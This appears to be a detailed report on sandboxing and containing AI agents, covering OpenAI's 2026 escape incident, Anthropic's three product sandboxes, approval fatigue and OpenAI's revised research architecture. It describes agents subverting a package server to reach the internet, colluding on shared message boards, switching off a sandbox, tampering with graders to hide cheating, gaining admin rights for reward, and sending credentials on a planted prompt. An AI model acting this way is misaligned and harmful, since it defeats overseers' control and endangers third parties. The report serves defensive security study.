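Without control of egress, a failure inside the sandbox can affect third parties. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet in a common way. It gave them an internal server that kept copies of software packages, so they didn't have to contact public package libraries directly. But the server could itself fetch material from outside. Once agents had subverted the server, they could use its connection, and it became their main route to the internet.

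OpenAI calls such routes transitive. To close them, engineers have to trace what each reachable service can reach, then what those services can reach, and so on. This is much more work than writing an allowlist for one sandbox, and they have to repeat it whenever a service changes.

CoSAI applies the same reasoning to an agent's connection to its model, which almost every agent needs. In the nine-model test, this connection was the only permitted way out of the sandbox, and agents turned it into a relay to the rest of the internet. The leak from Claude Cowork had a similar cause, since the files left through a destination that the product needed to work.

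These controls are not yet standard even at the leading companies. CoSAI notes that allowlists for outgoing traffic were still a goal on Anthropic's published safety roadmap in July 2026.

### Boundaries that stay in place

Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof also applies to a sandbox's settings. CoSAI cites a coding agent that nobody had attacked or asked to escape. It got around a list of forbidden programs, then switched off the sandbox so that it could continue its task.

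A larger version of this failure occurred in the July incident. Agents gained enough control over part of OpenAI's cloud environment to create new connections between it and the internet, which may have exposed some internal systems to outside traffic. OpenAI says that this played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it still concluded that neither workloads nor compromised services should be able to change their network boundary. The requirement needs to cover services because a supporting service may have legitimate rights over the network, and an agent that takes over the service gains those rights.

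Independent layers limit how far such a takeover can spread. In July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it. The two layers could fail independently of each other, but the package server was connected to both sides of them, and it then provided a way around both.

OpenAI now argues that every security objective needs overlapping controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. Designers are most likely to leave detection dependent on the other two. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Detection is not a separate layer if one break-in can expose both the protected systems and the means of monitoring them.

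Patching also matters, because a layer with a publicly known flaw may offer little protection against an agent that can look the flaw up. CoSAI considers it pointless to promise flawless software and instead asks for three things an auditor can check: no known exploitable flaw anywhere in the isolation path, a measured deadline for patches, and a named substitute control wherever a patch has to wait.

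### Credentials and delegated power

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server so that agents could download software. Agents needed only this credential to build a message board there in May. They exploited no vulnerability, because the credential already let them write where other agents could read. In June, the same credential was a first step towards administrator rights.

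Credentials that are too broad or last too long turn a small break-in into a large one. CoSAI says that a fixed database password and a reusable key to the private network made the damage at Hugging Face worse. It recommends credentials that cover one task and expire when the task ends. It is safer still if the agent never holds the credentials and a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to each approved request. NVIDIA makes the same recommendation, and also advises clearing sandboxes out regularly so that secrets do not accumulate in them. OpenAI had this problem on 19 July, when a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

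Many agents now delegate parts of a job to other agents that they start. Even in a perfect sandbox, a subagent can inherit all of its parent's permissions. CoSAI requires each agent to have its own identity and no more authority than its parent. If a downstream system cannot express a subagent's narrower limit, it should refuse the request.

### What an agent can reach and what it may do there

CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it is allowed to do with that resource, a distinction that sandboxes tend not to make. Its example is an Australian consumer agent, built on Claude, that was booking a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's without being asked to.

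This agent had legitimate access to the booking system and did not have to escape containment. Any sandbox that let it book a class would have let it send the cancellation too. Its permissions specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI's remedy is to authorize every action according to the person the agent is acting for, the action itself, the resource and the conditions. The agent could then cancel only its own user's bookings. Complete mediation would mean checking all four factors on every call, because checking only the destination would still allow the cancellation.

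The gym's software was also at fault, and a better booking system would have blocked the request. But an agent will encounter many badly built systems, and its designers can fix only their own software. ElBendary's "least agency" addresses the same gap by limiting the decisions an agent may make. CoSAI's version is narrower and probably easier to enforce, because a program can check whether a reservation belongs to the user. Neither helps much when the harmful action and the useful one involve the same resource.

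Some cases are hard to classify. CoSAI calls the UK AISI incident a containment failure because the agents reached systems they should not have been able to reach. Bhushan argues that the environment worked as its builders intended, but the agents' capabilities were broader than their intended authority. Bhushan's reading fits the facts better, since UK AISI had deliberately provided access to the open internet. The classification affects the remedy. Treating the incident as a containment failure implies that the institute should have closed the connection, which would have defeated the purpose of the test. On Bhushan's reading, the connection could stay, but something outside the agents had to restrict what they sent through it.

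### Agents that share a service

OpenAI's agents had independent tasks and were not supposed to work together. They exchanged credentials, tools and findings through the shared package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board on it. Responders later disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Once agents can communicate, they can all use what one of them discovers. When an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it posted them for the others. A barrier therefore has to withstand everything the group has learned, even if it would stop any agent working alone. Test scores also no longer measure what one agent can do. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved, so the agents were mostly pooling their efforts on tasks where working alone had failed.

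Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stresses in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026) that the package server was the agents' only permitted way out, and that they used it to divide up work. Isolating each agent more tightly would not have closed this channel, because every sandbox had to allow access to the server.

Green also mentions evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which get each agent that reads them to spread them. Nobody had yet seen one outside experiments, but a shared message board would be an obvious place for one to spread.

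One answer is OpenAI's plan to isolate, restrict or replace any service that stays within reach of high-risk workloads. OpenAI handles communication between agents mainly by training against it and escalating cases that monitors spot. It does not consider such communication harmful in itself, since it trains its models to collaborate through an official tool. The plan deals with the server, but agents have also communicated in public. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in the UK AISI tests, one agent left public offers to collaborate, and other agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Any two agents that can write to and read from the same website can communicate,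 so keeping them separate depends on their egress rules.

A second answer is that OpenAI had enough warning to intervene, whatever the weaknesses of its sandboxes. Green supplies much of the evidence. A team noticed the message board in late May and did nothing, and the rebuild in July left a weeks-old flaw in the machine's Linux kernel unpatched. Prompt action in May could well have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed the design, in which every agent could write to a server that every other agent could read. Green seems right about the design, and it is odd that the published lists give so little space to separation between agents. CoSAI comes closest with its advice to compare security events across runs.

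### Stopping a run

Agents can widen a breach quickly. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If operators cannot stop a run in time, every other failure can do damage for longer.

Stopping a run requires an alert, a decision to stop and a working switch. OpenAI got the alert on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server offline, and the next day OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the Hugging Face break-in began four days later.

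Alderson, a software commentator, calls this timeline damning but notes that false alarms are among the trickiest problems in security. A team that halted an evaluation at every alert would get little testing done. That is fair for ordinary alerts, but in June the alarm was real and responders had already identified its cause.

Shutdown was also slow. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all workloads from that family of research models by 23 July, but another copy was found on 29 July. OpenAI has since started building tools that can halt evaluations across the company.

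UK AISI responded quickly to unsanctioned activity but took days to detect it. The institute stopped its evaluations and isolated the affected systems within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. By then the activity had run from 25 to 28 July, according to an extract from the institute's technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

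Anthropic took longer to find its incidents. The earliest dates from April, as Willison notes, and the company found it in July by reading old logs. It has said that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. CoSAI draws the general lesson that containment should fail loudly. A blocked attempt is a useful warning only if someone hears about it, so refused connections and system calls should raise alerts, and the agent should not be able to edit the record.

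### Misconfiguration or capability?

Security practitioners disagree about what the incidents mean. Many see ordinary negligence. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), several security executives blame preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio argues that when safety testing depends on the environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Robert Costello of Merlin Group would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for systems designed to allow for human error.

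There were earlier incidents to learn from. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a case in which a misconfigured firewall let an agent get outside a tester's network and scan other systems. At the security startup Armadin, an agent in a basic exercise tried to break out of its virtual machine because the answer might be outside it. Armadin added guardrails and rules of engagement.

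Hermes summarises similar views from interviews that CSO Online conducted in October. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, attributed the Hugging Face incident to a containment gap caused by bad configuration rather than to the agents' brilliance. Dan Wallach of RAND was struck that the incident continued unnoticed for days. Hermes goes further and calls containment a solved problem. It contrasts OpenAI with Mistral, which noticed its model trying to work outside the test environment and cut it off.

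The opposing view is that ordinary sandboxing is no longer strong enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine. The engineer suspected that it would, and how often and how it succeeded "removed all doubt". Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, meaning too many features in which an agent might find a flaw, and that even a simulated display adds to the risk.

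In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call July's events a "clear warning shot" about developers' ability to contain their models. They regard the incident as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. An earlier Claude model had also left a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to hack anyone.

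Both camps have something to gain from their explanations. Some of the executives who blame bad configuration sell security products, and an AI company looks better if an incident is attributed to unprecedented capability than to an ignored alarm. Anthropic's incident supports the bad-configuration explanation, since its models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. UK AISI's incident supports neither explanation, because the connection was open by design.

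In OpenAI's incident, the shared credential, the unpatched kernel and the decision to let the run continue were failures of ordinary practice, and fixing any of them might have limited the damage. But the agents also found several flaws in the package server that its developer did not know about, so no configuration guide would have listed them. After OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable, agents found another way through within days.

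So "solved problem" overstates what better practice would achieve. It would have caught the June activity and probably prevented most of the other incidents, but systems can now tolerate less error. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. The decade-old mistake in the system-call filter, for example, was elementary, but it took capable models to turn it into an escape route. The Trail of Bits result is likewise evidence against default virtual machines, with all their optional features, but it leaves open how secure a stripped-down one would be.

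## Containment in released products: three designs from Anthropic

A released product has to contain an agent without getting in the way of customers, who mainly want to get their work done. A test environment can be less convenient, because the people running it know they are handling something risky. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, explains why the company chose a different design for each of three products. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented for anyone to know how far to trust them, called it a fantastic overview. However, Anthropic chose which failures to describe, and most of the figures come from inside the company.

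The designs looked like this in May:

| Product | Main worry | Barrier | What the agent can still reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | Code that attacks Anthropic's servers or other customers | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the session, and connected services | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code, for developers | Damage to the developer's machine, or leaks from it | Operating-system sandbox, plus approval prompts | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | The user has to judge commands |
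| Claude Cowork, for office work | The same, with a user who cannot judge commands | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selects, and connected services | A full virtual machine to start and run |

### A temporary container for claude.ai

When Claude writes code during a claude.ai chat, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container isolated by gVisor's second kernel. Each session has its own file system, which lasts only as long as the session. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so the threat model is that of any cloud service that runs strangers' programs. Anthropic has to protect its infrastructure from the code and each customer from the others.

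Most of the work before launch was therefore conventional: network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers. The engineers concentrated their review on the parts they had written themselves, because nobody had yet attacked them. Well-resourced attackers had been probing gVisor and the seccomp filter since long before anyone built agents.

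A temporary file system also gives planted instructions fewer places to persist, because the session leaves no files behind. If such an instruction gets into a project file or an agent's saved memory, the agent loads it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects this problem to grow.

This design makes the agent less useful because it cannot keep a workspace from one day to the next or work on the files on a user's computer. These limits may be fine for a question about an uploaded spreadsheet, but they rule out most software development.

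### An operating-system sandbox for Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, with access to its files, command line and network connection. The first version relied on the developer for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because a typical user can read shell commands, knows which ones delete things, and already installs code from strangers several times a week.

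Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one, and they approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's data. The company responded with a sandbox built on existing sandboxing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other permitted places. It cannot connect to the network directly. Its connections go to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against an allowlist that starts empty. The same limits apply to any program the command starts.

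Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox needs to limit both network and filesystem access. With an open network connection, an agent could send out the developer's keys. If it could write anywhere, it could regain network access by changing the files that block it.

Within these limits, most commands can run without prompting the user, and the number of prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but having fewer prompts may improve safety indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

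According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox restricts only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux subsystem. Even when it is on, sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials for cloud services and other machines. *Beyond permission prompts* promised that a compromised Claude Code could not steal such keys, but with these defaults only the network limit prevents this, unless the user also blocks access to the files.

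Complete mediation requires running the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary, which can be a container, a virtual machine or a version of the sandbox that wraps the entire program. Anthropic advises that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for unattended runs.

### What an approval prompt is worth

Most permission requests are harmless and deserve approval, so an approval rate of 93% does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, provides better evidence. By then the approval rate had reached 97%. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command would not have run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.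 The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Paid testers may also tire faster. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and a barrier that stops only one dangerous command in twenty probably provides little protection.

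Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what is about to happen in terms the user cares about, which a single command rarely does. Experienced users also seem to see less value in reviewing each action. According to the May account, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more while it works. To interrupt at the right time, someone has to notice that the agent has drifted off course, which gets harder as its commands get longer or several agents work at once.

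Many users had avoided the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

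Auto mode seems clearly better than tired people clicking "approve", but it is not containment. Anthropic's documentation describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and in the experiment it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. A new Claude Code user gets the classifier automatically but has to switch on the sandbox. This fits poorly with the first principle in the May account, which is to contain the agent through its environment before steering the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a practical reason: sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because users must configure each new capability.

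### How OpenAI set the defaults for Codex

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, which serves the same kind of user on the same kind of machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs local commands in an operating-system sandbox from the start, with the network off and writing limited to the workspace, and asks for approval before going beyond those limits.

OpenAI also has a classifier, called Auto-review, but it reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent instead approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to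 continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The ratios will vary with the work and the configuration, and they do not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. But the arrangement limits the harm from a mistaken approval, because only that action runs outside the sandbox and everything else remains subject to limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, no such limits apply to an action that the classifier wrongly approves.

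OpenAI (2026) describes an even stricter policy for its own employees, which requires the sandbox and does not let them override it. Its network rules allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Neither company put developers' agents in a virtual machine by default, although one would isolate them better. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI decided against it. Windows offers a disposable virtual machine, but Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include the feature. Another Windows mechanism isolates apps well if their makers know in advance what the apps will need, but a coding agent may need almost anything.

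OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The first prototype gave sandboxed commands a special identity and allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. This controlled files well. The prototype also changed network settings so that common tools would fail to connect, but a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says it was not designed to withstand hostile code. OpenAI had wanted the prototype to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall, but later dropped that requirement. Setup now creates separate Windows accounts for sandboxed commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. The operating system enforces this rule even on programs that ignore the network settings. The tradeoff is that users need administrator rights once, during setup,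 and OpenAI has more parts to maintain.

### A virtual machine for Claude Cowork

Cowork, like Claude Code, works on files on the user's computer, but Anthropic decided against reusing Claude Code's design because of who would be using Cowork. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork use is outside software development, with business operations and content creation the largest categories. Somebody reconciling a quarter's accounts can't be expected to recognise that a line of shell code will search a folder and delete every matching file. Anthropic argues that if approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, the boundary has to be absolute and always on.

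In the August experiment, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, presumably because they weren't paying attention. This suggests that lack of expertise was only part of the problem. The case for a boundary that doesn't rely on approvals is therefore stronger than Anthropic argued in May, and it applies to developers too.

Cowork's virtual machine used the hypervisor supplied with macOS or Windows. It had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running programs. The host computer was supposed to expose only the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude settings. Passwords stayed in the host's password store. The virtual machine received a session token with limited permissions, which could be revoked without affecting the user's login.

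Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operated outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent took complete control of the virtual machine. Anthropic kept the other four simple.

The agent could still ruin the selected folder. To limit this, Cowork offers three levels of access: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Company administrators can also restrict which folders staff may share. Folders can contain links to places outside them, so the software has to check where a link leads before allowing or refusing access.

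Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that the security firm Accomplish AI got Cowork to read and change files on a Mac outside the shared folder. Cowork therefore did not meet the requirement that the folder limit hold even against an agent in full control of its virtual machine. Anthropic issued no specific patch, although Cowork's newer cloud version avoids the problem by default.

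### What changed when the agent loop moved out

Cowork's agent loop, which sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, at first ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. This had an advantage over Claude Code because no process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from running inside it. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can get that process to make an exception.

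If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. It judged that this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network connections were available to any code the agent ran.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists what else ran on the host after the move: file reads and writes in connected folders, web page fetches, and tool servers that came with plug-ins. The hypervisor no longer isolated the computer from these actions. Anthropic's own permission system controlled them instead, and a mistake in that system could expose files that would have been invisible from inside the virtual machine.

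Anthropic had practical reasons for moving the local tool servers as well. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, they tended to break when it was updated, and some had to communicate with other programs on the computer. The company now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators can switch them off.

### From the user's computer to the cloud

Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that users on these plans can't switch back. Organisations' existing desktop deployments can still run locally. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), explained that people disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and performance, and that work stopped when they closed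 their laptops.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The agent loop and the code it runs are both inside the sandbox. All traffic leaving the sandbox passes through an outside proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure. The only credentials in the sandbox are tokens that expire within hours, and the credentials for connected services such as email never enter it.

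This design is close to that of claude.ai, except that the agent can reach some files on the user's computer. It requests local files through the desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected and only while the app is open. An agent that broke out of its sandbox would now be on Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's laptop. The drawback is that any local file the agent opens is processed on Anthropic's servers. For new tasks that have to stay on the user's own computer, Anthropic recommends Claude Code, which it designed for people who can read shell commands.

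### Input trusted before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it was processing material from the folder before it asked. In one case, this material was settings that could contain commands.

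The design lacked a requirement that nothing from an untrusted folder take effect before the user consents. Anthropic has changed the product so that it reads or runs a project's configuration only after the user accepts. Complete mediation usually means checking every route, but here the check existed and ran too late. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with as much suspicion as a request from the internet, even if it feels local.

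### A harmful instruction from the user

In a February 2026 test of Anthropic's staff, a researcher at the company tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

The 96% comes from one prompt in one exercise, so it is not a general failure rate. Attacks succeed far less often on the benchmark of planted instructions mentioned earlier, and the difference is where the instruction came from. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user appeared to want the credentials sent. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have sent them too.

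According to Anthropic, only limits on the environment would have prevented the transfer, either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or an egress rule that blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it. Claude Code currently provides neither by default because its sandbox is off. With the sandbox on, the allowlist restricts where a command can send data, but the credentials stay readable until the user protects them separately. Auto mode now has a sensible rule against ever approving the transfer of secrets to an outside address, but a classifier enforces it and can make mistakes.

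After the exercise, staff discussed the prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might follow it. The team added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### An allowlist entry grants every function behind it

In the Cowork leak described earlier, which went through Anthropic's own service, the egress proxy checked where requests were going but was not required to check whose account they used.

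Anthropic could not easily add this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's software. Only the virtual machine has the information to tell them apart, so Anthropic put the new check for the session's credential in a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere. It probably offers less protection than an outside check would against an agent that has taken control of the virtual machine.

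Anthropic now holds that an allowlist entry grants every function the listed service offers. If so, the length of the list is a poor measure of its safety. A single entry for a file-sharing site could permit uploads to any account there, while a dozen entries for read-only reference pages might permit very little. Reviewers have to check what each service lets a visitor do, and for whom.

*Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower grant of access in the web version of Claude Code. The agent has to send its changes to the code-hosting site GitHub, but it never holds the user's GitHub credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, including whether it writes to the one branch of the project that the agent may change. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards it. Somebody has to build such a check for each service, which may be why plain lists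 of allowed addresses remain common.

### Isolation that shut out the customer's security software

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to look for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could detect only that a virtual machine was running, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked inspection from outside.

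The system worked as designed, but the design did not require that the customer's security team be able to see what the agent was doing. This visibility matters most to companies whose compliance rules demand it. Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators export event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is no substitute for live monitoring. In the earlier desktop version, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs. Companies can now retrieve it through Anthropic's compliance service, but their endpoint software still cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, or cloud sessions, which do not run on the companies' computers.

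OpenAI's lighter sandbox leaves more of the agent's activity visible to the security team. When endpoint software at OpenAI flags something Codex has done, the team can compare the alert with Codex's own logs, which record the user's request, the approval decisions, the results of each tool and any blocked connections. The alert shows what happened on the machine, and the logs help explain why. A virtual machine separates the agent from its host more strongly, but a company that uses one has to get both kinds of information from the agent's developer.

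### Custom parts failed where long-tested ones held

Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held across all three products, while flaws appeared in the components it built around them, including the allowlist proxy and the startup code that read project settings too early. A plausible explanation is that thousands of people have attacked the standard components over many years and their makers have fixed the flaws found, while a new proxy has been examined only by its developers and perhaps a few reviewers.

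The lesson has limits. Long use does not guarantee that a component is sound, as the Copy Fail flaw in the Linux kernel showed. The comparison also favours the standard components because their job was simpler. A hypervisor keeps two systems apart, which is much the same task for every customer. The failed proxy had to decide whether a particular upload was legitimate. That depends on how Cowork uses Anthropic's service, and standard products do not include that information.

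Anthropic remedied the leak with another custom proxy. OpenAI also had to write its own Windows sandbox, though it built it largely from existing Windows mechanisms such as user accounts, file permissions and the firewall. Without custom code, Codex would have had no sandbox on Windows, where Claude Code still runs commands without one unless the user installs the Linux subsystem. Anthropic's practice before it launched code execution in claude.ai is more useful advice than avoiding custom code altogether. It used standard components as much as possible and spent its review effort on what it had to write itself.

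## Containment during training and evaluation: OpenAI's research systems

Developers have to contain a model while they train and evaluate it, long before it reaches a product. OpenAI has described this setting in detail because its containment failed there in July 2026. The company published a new architecture in August and had changed it considerably by November.

### Why research is harder to contain than a product

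A model in development is less predictable than a released one because nobody has much experience of how it behaves and, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out, it may not have finished its safety training.

Developers also switch off some safeguards to test a model's abilities. A test of hacking ability reveals little if a classifier blocks every attempt, so OpenAI ran July's evaluations without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's agent software and standing instructions could cut a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same evaluation. Tests of raw ability lack this protection, so they depend much more heavily on containment.

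Research workloads can be larger than anything a customer runs. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluids. Training also produces far more actions than people could review one by one.

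During training, a model can learn to exploit gaps in the boundary around it, and closing a gap does not undo what the model has learned. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attempt that succeeds by crossing the boundary still earns a high score unless the scoring software detects the violation. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a post on a simulated social media site a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, but the agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and earned the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage in July. That model had also trained during the weeks when agents had their first message board,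 and in July its agents built another.

Containment can lead an agent to try to escape if it makes a task impossible. In May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, but its sandbox blocked the internet, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent looked for a solution for a long time and eventually attacked the package server, one of the few things it could reach. When a customer's agent gets stuck, the customer can clarify the task or give up, but an RL run contains so many tasks that OpenAI finds it difficult to make sure each one has a legitimate solution.

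### What the earlier design relied on

Before July, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connection separately. Depending on the work, some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, some could install software from the internal package server, and some could get web content through WebCache, a service that applied central rules. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and thought this arrangement balanced security against usefulness.

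Its weakness was that the exceptions to isolation ran through shared services that had their own outside connections. In May, agents used WebCache to create material on an outside website as well as to read. In July, the package server became the main way out. Both cases resemble the leak from Claude Cowork, in which permission to reach a service included more functions than the designers intended.

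### The requirements OpenAI set in August

The August architecture assumes that a previously unknown attack may compromise any single service, machine or workload (a training run, an evaluation or another research job).

OpenAI requires high-risk or untrusted code from a model to run inside a virtual machine. It also requires stronger isolation for conventional software that a model's output could compromise, such as grading programs, which must read whatever the agent submits. In July, some agents tried to tamper with the grader's container to hide that they had cheated.

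Code in a stripped-down virtual machine can escape only through the virtualisation layer, which includes the simulated disks and network cards. The Stack reports that this makes an escape substantially harder but not impossible. The systems that manage the host machines also belong to the trusted base, because anyone who controls a virtual machine's host can usually undo its isolation. Later in July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster, or group of machines, that supported OpenAI's virtual machines.

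The second requirement is two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If an agent takes over the sandbox, the cluster's controls should still apply. Both layers limit connections to OpenAI's internal systems as well as to the internet. High-risk workloads must have no direct or indirect route to the internet except a service that supplies cached web content. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service only in cases OpenAI approves.

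Third, OpenAI has to harden, replace or remove supporting services that agents can reach. It tried to repair the package server in early July, but the fix did not last. Removing a service also eliminates its undiscovered flaws, but researchers then have to do without it or build something simpler. By 18 August OpenAI had reconfigured its systems to remove some potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges.

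Fourth, neither a workload nor a compromised service may change its own network limits or create a new outgoing route. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits. Some account has permission to edit the firewall rules, so the requirement holds only if agents cannot take over that account or any service that can act on its behalf.

The last requirement is a fast way to halt evaluations. OpenAI planned tools that would find and stop runs by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Stopping runs by category is useful when agents have been communicating, because stopping only one agent leaves the others running with the information it sent them.

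### One compromise must not open a way out

OpenAI designed these controls so that an agent that takes over one workload or one supporting service still has no unauthorised way to reach the internet or OpenAI's other networks.

The old package server broke this rule, since taking it over was enough to reach the internet. Under the new design, if an agent takes over such a server, a firewall outside the server should still block the traffic, and the server should be unable to change that firewall. Similarly, an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine should still be subject to the cluster's network controls.

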